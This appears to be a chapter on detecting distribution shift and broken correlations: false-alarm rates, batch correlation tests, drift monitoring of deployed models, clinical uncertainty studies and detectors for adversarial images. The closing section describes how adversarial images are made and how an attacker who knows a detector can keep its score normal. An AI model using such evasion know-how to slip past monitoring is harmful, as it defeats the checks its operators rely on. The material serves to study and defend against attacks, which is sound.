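In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. They used 19 tasks, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and penalized each step of help. The methods had no access to the expert or the test conditions during training.

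No method was best on more than three of the 19 tasks, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods on several. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities or logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD on 10 tasks. The tasks involve many kinds of change, and their version of CoinRun makes the levels harder without separating the coin from the wall. The results show that deciding when to ask for help is a general problem, but they do not measure how well agents respond to broken correlations.

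Danesh and colleagues also trained controllers with access to the test conditions, which did substantially better on 10 tasks. On 15 of the 19, controllers did better when their inputs included the raw observation than when they included only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This agrees with the CoinRun result and suggests that a monitor should receive the agent's observations directly, because training an agent to complete a task does not ensure that its features record what has changed.

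## Setting thresholds, testing batches and facing an adversary

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when inputs with broken correlations are rare. Testing inputs in batches reduces this problem, because a change in correlation that is hard to recognise in one input can be obvious across a batch of thirty.

### False alarms when breaks are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs but also flags 5 percent of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are real.

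Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds that an alarm is real = (odds that an input is OOD) × (share of OOD inputs flagged) / (share of normal inputs flagged)

In the example, the odds that an alarm is real are 1/999 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.019. Catching every OOD input would raise them only to 0.020. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 0.1 percent, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise them to 0.95, so about half the alarms would be real.

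A stricter threshold also misses more OOD inputs, and the number missed depends on the detector. The table uses the gap between the two thermometers' readings as the score. It assumes that the correlation is normally 0.99 and that 1 pair in 1,000 comes from a state in which the readings are independent.

| Threshold for the gap | Normal pairs flagged | Broken pairs caught | Alarms that are real |
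|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 5% | 84% | 1.7% |
| 0.36 | 1% | 80% | 7% |
| 0.47 | 0.1% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.55 | 0.01% | 70% | 87% |

With one pair of readings a minute, the first threshold produces 72 false alarms a day and the last produces about one a week. The strict threshold catches only slightly fewer broken pairs here because most of them have large gaps. If the correlation instead fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a threshold that flags 0.1 percent of normal pairs would catch only 14 percent of the broken ones.

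AUROC is the same in every row of the table, so some researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of anomalies caught. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports both measures. But precision depends on the mix of inputs in the test. The paper's 50 percent baseline corresponds to equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, so its precision figures would be much lower if only 1 in 1,000 images were anomalous.

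### Choosing a threshold without OOD examples

Engineers rarely have examples of the broken correlations they want to detect. They can still limit false alarms by scoring normal data held out of training and placing the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. This sets the false alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown.

Strict thresholds need a lot of ordinary data. Among 10,000 held-out inputs, only about 10 exceed the 99.9th percentile, so the actual false alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended. The chi-squared formula for Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem, but it assumes normally distributed inputs, and real data often have more extreme values than that distribution predicts.

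The held-out data also have to cover the conditions in which the detector will run. Ullah, Mengersen and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities*, set thresholds from 600,000 records of network traffic that contained no attacks. They computed the principal components of this traffic and repeatedly resampled it to find how much the spread along each component varies by chance. In new traffic, they selected the components whose spread was larger than chance would explain and scored each connection on those components alone.

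The method caught 99.8 percent of attack connections, but its false alarm rate was high, even though the threshold for a connection was meant to flag 1 in 10,000 clean ones. Much of the normal traffic recorded during attacks exceeded the threshold. Ullah and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have disturbed this traffic, or that some attack connections were mislabeled. Before setting the thresholds, they removed 79 records with unusually large values from the supposedly clean data.

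### Harmless breaks and undetected errors

An alarm can correctly flag a change in the inputs that causes no error, as when someone moves thermometer B and the model uses only A. A model can also make errors that set off no alarm, as when the tenant turns up the thermostat. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes both limits for risk-assessment models whose true outcomes arrive late.

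An older study of hospital records, *Trust Issues* (2020), found examples of both mismatches. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. For each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, they computed six statistics over seven time windows, which gave 588 features.

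They then left one group of patients out of training at a time and tested whether the models were less certain about that group. Each group was defined by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. The models included single neural networks, ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks. For comparison, an autoencoder and a simple density model scored how unusual each patient was. On ordinary patients, most models predicted death with an AUROC of about 0.85.

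Newborns were the only group in MIMIC-III that the methods could reliably distinguish from the training patients. A warning would have been useful there, because most models had an AUROC of about 0.35 for predicting newborns' deaths, which is worse than chance. Uncertainty was barely better than random guessing at recognising emergency admissions, yet the AUROC for predicting death in that group fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. Part of this drop may come from less training data, since leaving out emergency admissions removed 87 percent of the patients.

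The other mismatch appeared when models trained on one database were tested on another. In a two-dimensional plot, patients from MIMIC-III and eICU formed almost completely separate groups, but standard neural networks trained on either database predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.87. An alarm for every patient from the new database would have correctly detected unfamiliar data but exaggerated the risk of error.

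Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more confident as the values became more extreme. One exception was an anchored ensemble, in which each member is penalised for moving its weights away from its own random values rather than from zero. This can preserve differences between members in directions that the training data do not constrain, as in the thermometer ensemble without a weight penalty.

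These patient groups differed in many ways at once, so the study does not isolate broken correlations. It does show that a group can differ clearly from the training data even when its individual members do not. In MIMIC-III, group averages differed significantly in 30 to 70 percent of the features, although individual patients were hard to tell apart. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends comparing whole samples from before and after deployment, but warns that such tests can miss changes when there are many features.

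### What a batch adds

Suppose the correlation between two thermometers falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The gap in a single pair of readings detects this with an AUROC of about 0.73. With 30 pairs, an engineer can estimate the new correlation r and compare it with the old one using Fisher's transformation:

z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For n independent pairs of normally distributed readings, z(r) is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The old correlation has a z of 1.47 and the new one 0.55. With 30 pairs the standard error is 0.19, so the expected change is 4.8 standard errors.

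An alarm threshold of 3.3 standard errors flags about 0.1 percent of normal batches and 93 percent of broken ones. The single-pair test caught only 14 percent at the same false alarm rate. If 1 batch in 1,000 is broken, about half the batch alarms are real.

The number of pairs needed rises quickly for smaller changes. The table shows how many it takes for the expected change to reach the same 4.8 standard errors:

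| Change in correlation | AUROC for one pair | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 20 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.73 | 30 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.61 | 168 |
| 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.54 | 529 |

The calculation assumes that the break affects the whole batch. If only 3 of the 30 pairs come from the new state, the expected correlation is 0.86, less than one standard error from its old value. A batch test can therefore miss a brief fault that a single extreme gap would reveal. It also cannot run until the batch is full, and it does not identify which inputs are wrong.

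Successive sensor readings are not independent. If each thermometer's readings have a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, about 3,000 successive pairs of readings from two thermometers carry as much information about the correlation between them as 30 independent pairs.

Testing more correlations produces more false alarms. 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per pair produces about five false alarms per batch on average. Dividing a 5 percent false alarm rate for the whole batch equally among the pairs raises the threshold to 4.4 standard errors. The test would then catch the fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 about 65 percent of the time.

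An engineer can use both kinds of test. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, describes hybrid designs that evaluate some events as they happen and run other checks on accumulated data. Such a monitor could check each pair for a very large gap and recompute the correlation every hour.

### Tests for deployed models

Many monitoring systems compare each feature's new distribution with its old one, which cannot reveal a change only in the correlations between features. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on such changes from a survey, *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024). Feature-by-feature tests performed close to chance, while tests that compared the joint distributions did better.

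Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, simulated 100 features that were independent at first and then had a correlation between 0.05 and 0.08 for every pair. They split the training data, familiar data from the same distribution and the new data into 100 batches each. They measured the distance from each training batch to a familiar batch and to a new batch, then used a t-test to check whether the two distances differed on average.

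The best distance was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probability densities. With it, the test missed at most 5 percent of the changes and raised a false alarm in 6 percent of trials without a change. Feature-by-feature tests missed 91 to 99 percent of the changes. The paper's formula also gives the new data a different mean, but this seems to be a misprint, because feature-by-feature tests would easily have caught a shift in the mean.

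These correlations are tiny, but there are 4,950 of them, so at a correlation of 0.05 the variance of the sum of all 100 features is almost six times what it was when the features were independent. A change of 0.05 in one pair would be much harder to find. The choice of distance also matters. The Kullback-Leibler test missed over 90 percent of small shifts in every feature's mean, while the feature-by-feature tests missed none. An engineer who does not know what kind of change to expect therefore needs both kinds of test.

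Pullu and colleagues ran joint tests on a much larger scale, using a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol. Their best method, maximum mean discrepancy with random Fourier features, takes cosines of random weighted sums of the columns and compares their averages in old and new data. This can detect a broken correlation. In the thermometer example, the average of cos(A − B) falls from 0.99 when the correlation is 0.99 to 0.37 when the readings are independent, while the average of cos(A) stays the same.

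With a threshold set on data from before the change, the method caught 80.4 percent of strong changes, with a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent. It caught none of the weak ones, which altered less than 0.6 percent of the labels. However, Pullu and colleagues made these changes to an artificial label they had added to the table, not to the correlations among its features. The result shows that a joint test can run on data of this size, but not how well it would detect a broken correlation between two features.

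Harmless differences caused false alarms in this table too. One feature-by-feature test raised an alarm on every part of the data, mainly because columns of identification numbers had different values in the old and new samples. All the tests also flagged one stretch in which ordinary daily traffic patterns changed.

An operator who gets an alarm also needs to know which sensor to check. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) test whether each sensor's distribution, given the readings of all the others, has changed. They fit one joint distribution to old readings and another to new ones. For each sensor, they compare how quickly the log density changes under the two fits when that sensor's reading changes and the others stay fixed. The sensor with the largest difference is the most likely source of the shift.

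To test the method, they simulated 25 related sensors and shuffled the values of one. The simulated readings were independent over time, so shuffling broke the correlations without also making the readings jumpy, which it had done in the control tasks. When the other sensors explained roughly a third of the shuffled sensor's variance, the method detected the change and identified the right sensor 96 percent of the time, while tests that checked each feature separately caught almost none of the changes. When the other sensors explained only about 2 percent, the method's success rate fell to 13 percent.

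Real data were harder because their correlations changed naturally over time. Kulinski and colleagues used records of household energy use, gas sensor readings and COVID-19 deaths. A threshold that treated all readings as interchangeable raised an alarm on every batch. They then set the threshold using continuous stretches of clean data to allow for natural drift. This threshold was so high that the method caught only 9 percent of the changes in the energy data, 2 percent in the gas data and none in the COVID-19 data. After they shuffled the time order of each dataset to remove the drift, the same procedure caught 96, 100 and 83 percent.

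A more flexible density model raised detection on the original energy data to 63 percent, but 45 percent of its alarms were false. In these tests, the main difficulty was telling a new break from ordinary changes in the correlations. A monitor could allow for some of these changes by comparing new readings with earlier ones from the same season or time of day.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to detect such images by looking for unusual combinations of pixels. They measured each image along the principal components of the training images and divided each value by its standard deviation in training. Their anomaly score was the variance of these scaled values across the lowest-ranked components, where training images hardly vary.

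They tested two ways of making adversarial images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For the first, the score had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three collections. For the second, the AUROC was 1.00 on MNIST and between 0.92 and 0.93 on the other two. On MNIST, every image made the first way scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for normal images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reproduced the MNIST result and found a simple reason for it. Pixels at the border of MNIST digits are almost always black, the same property that causes problems for Bayesian networks. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the training variance. Adversarial images usually have slightly brighter borders, and dividing this slight difference by such a small spread produces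 an enormous score.

The detector had found a real break in a regularity of the training data, but the regularity came from how MNIST's creators centred each digit inside a border. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier found a signal on CIFAR-10, possibly because they made their adversarial images differently.

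Low-variance directions can still be informative when they come from a network's features instead of raw pixels. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that one common kind of adversarial image varied more than normal images along these directions in a CIFAR-10 network. But an attacker who knows how a detector works can often keep its score normal, and Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers can game any narrow measure. The detection rate for images that weren't designed to evade the detector is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector will perform against such an attacker.
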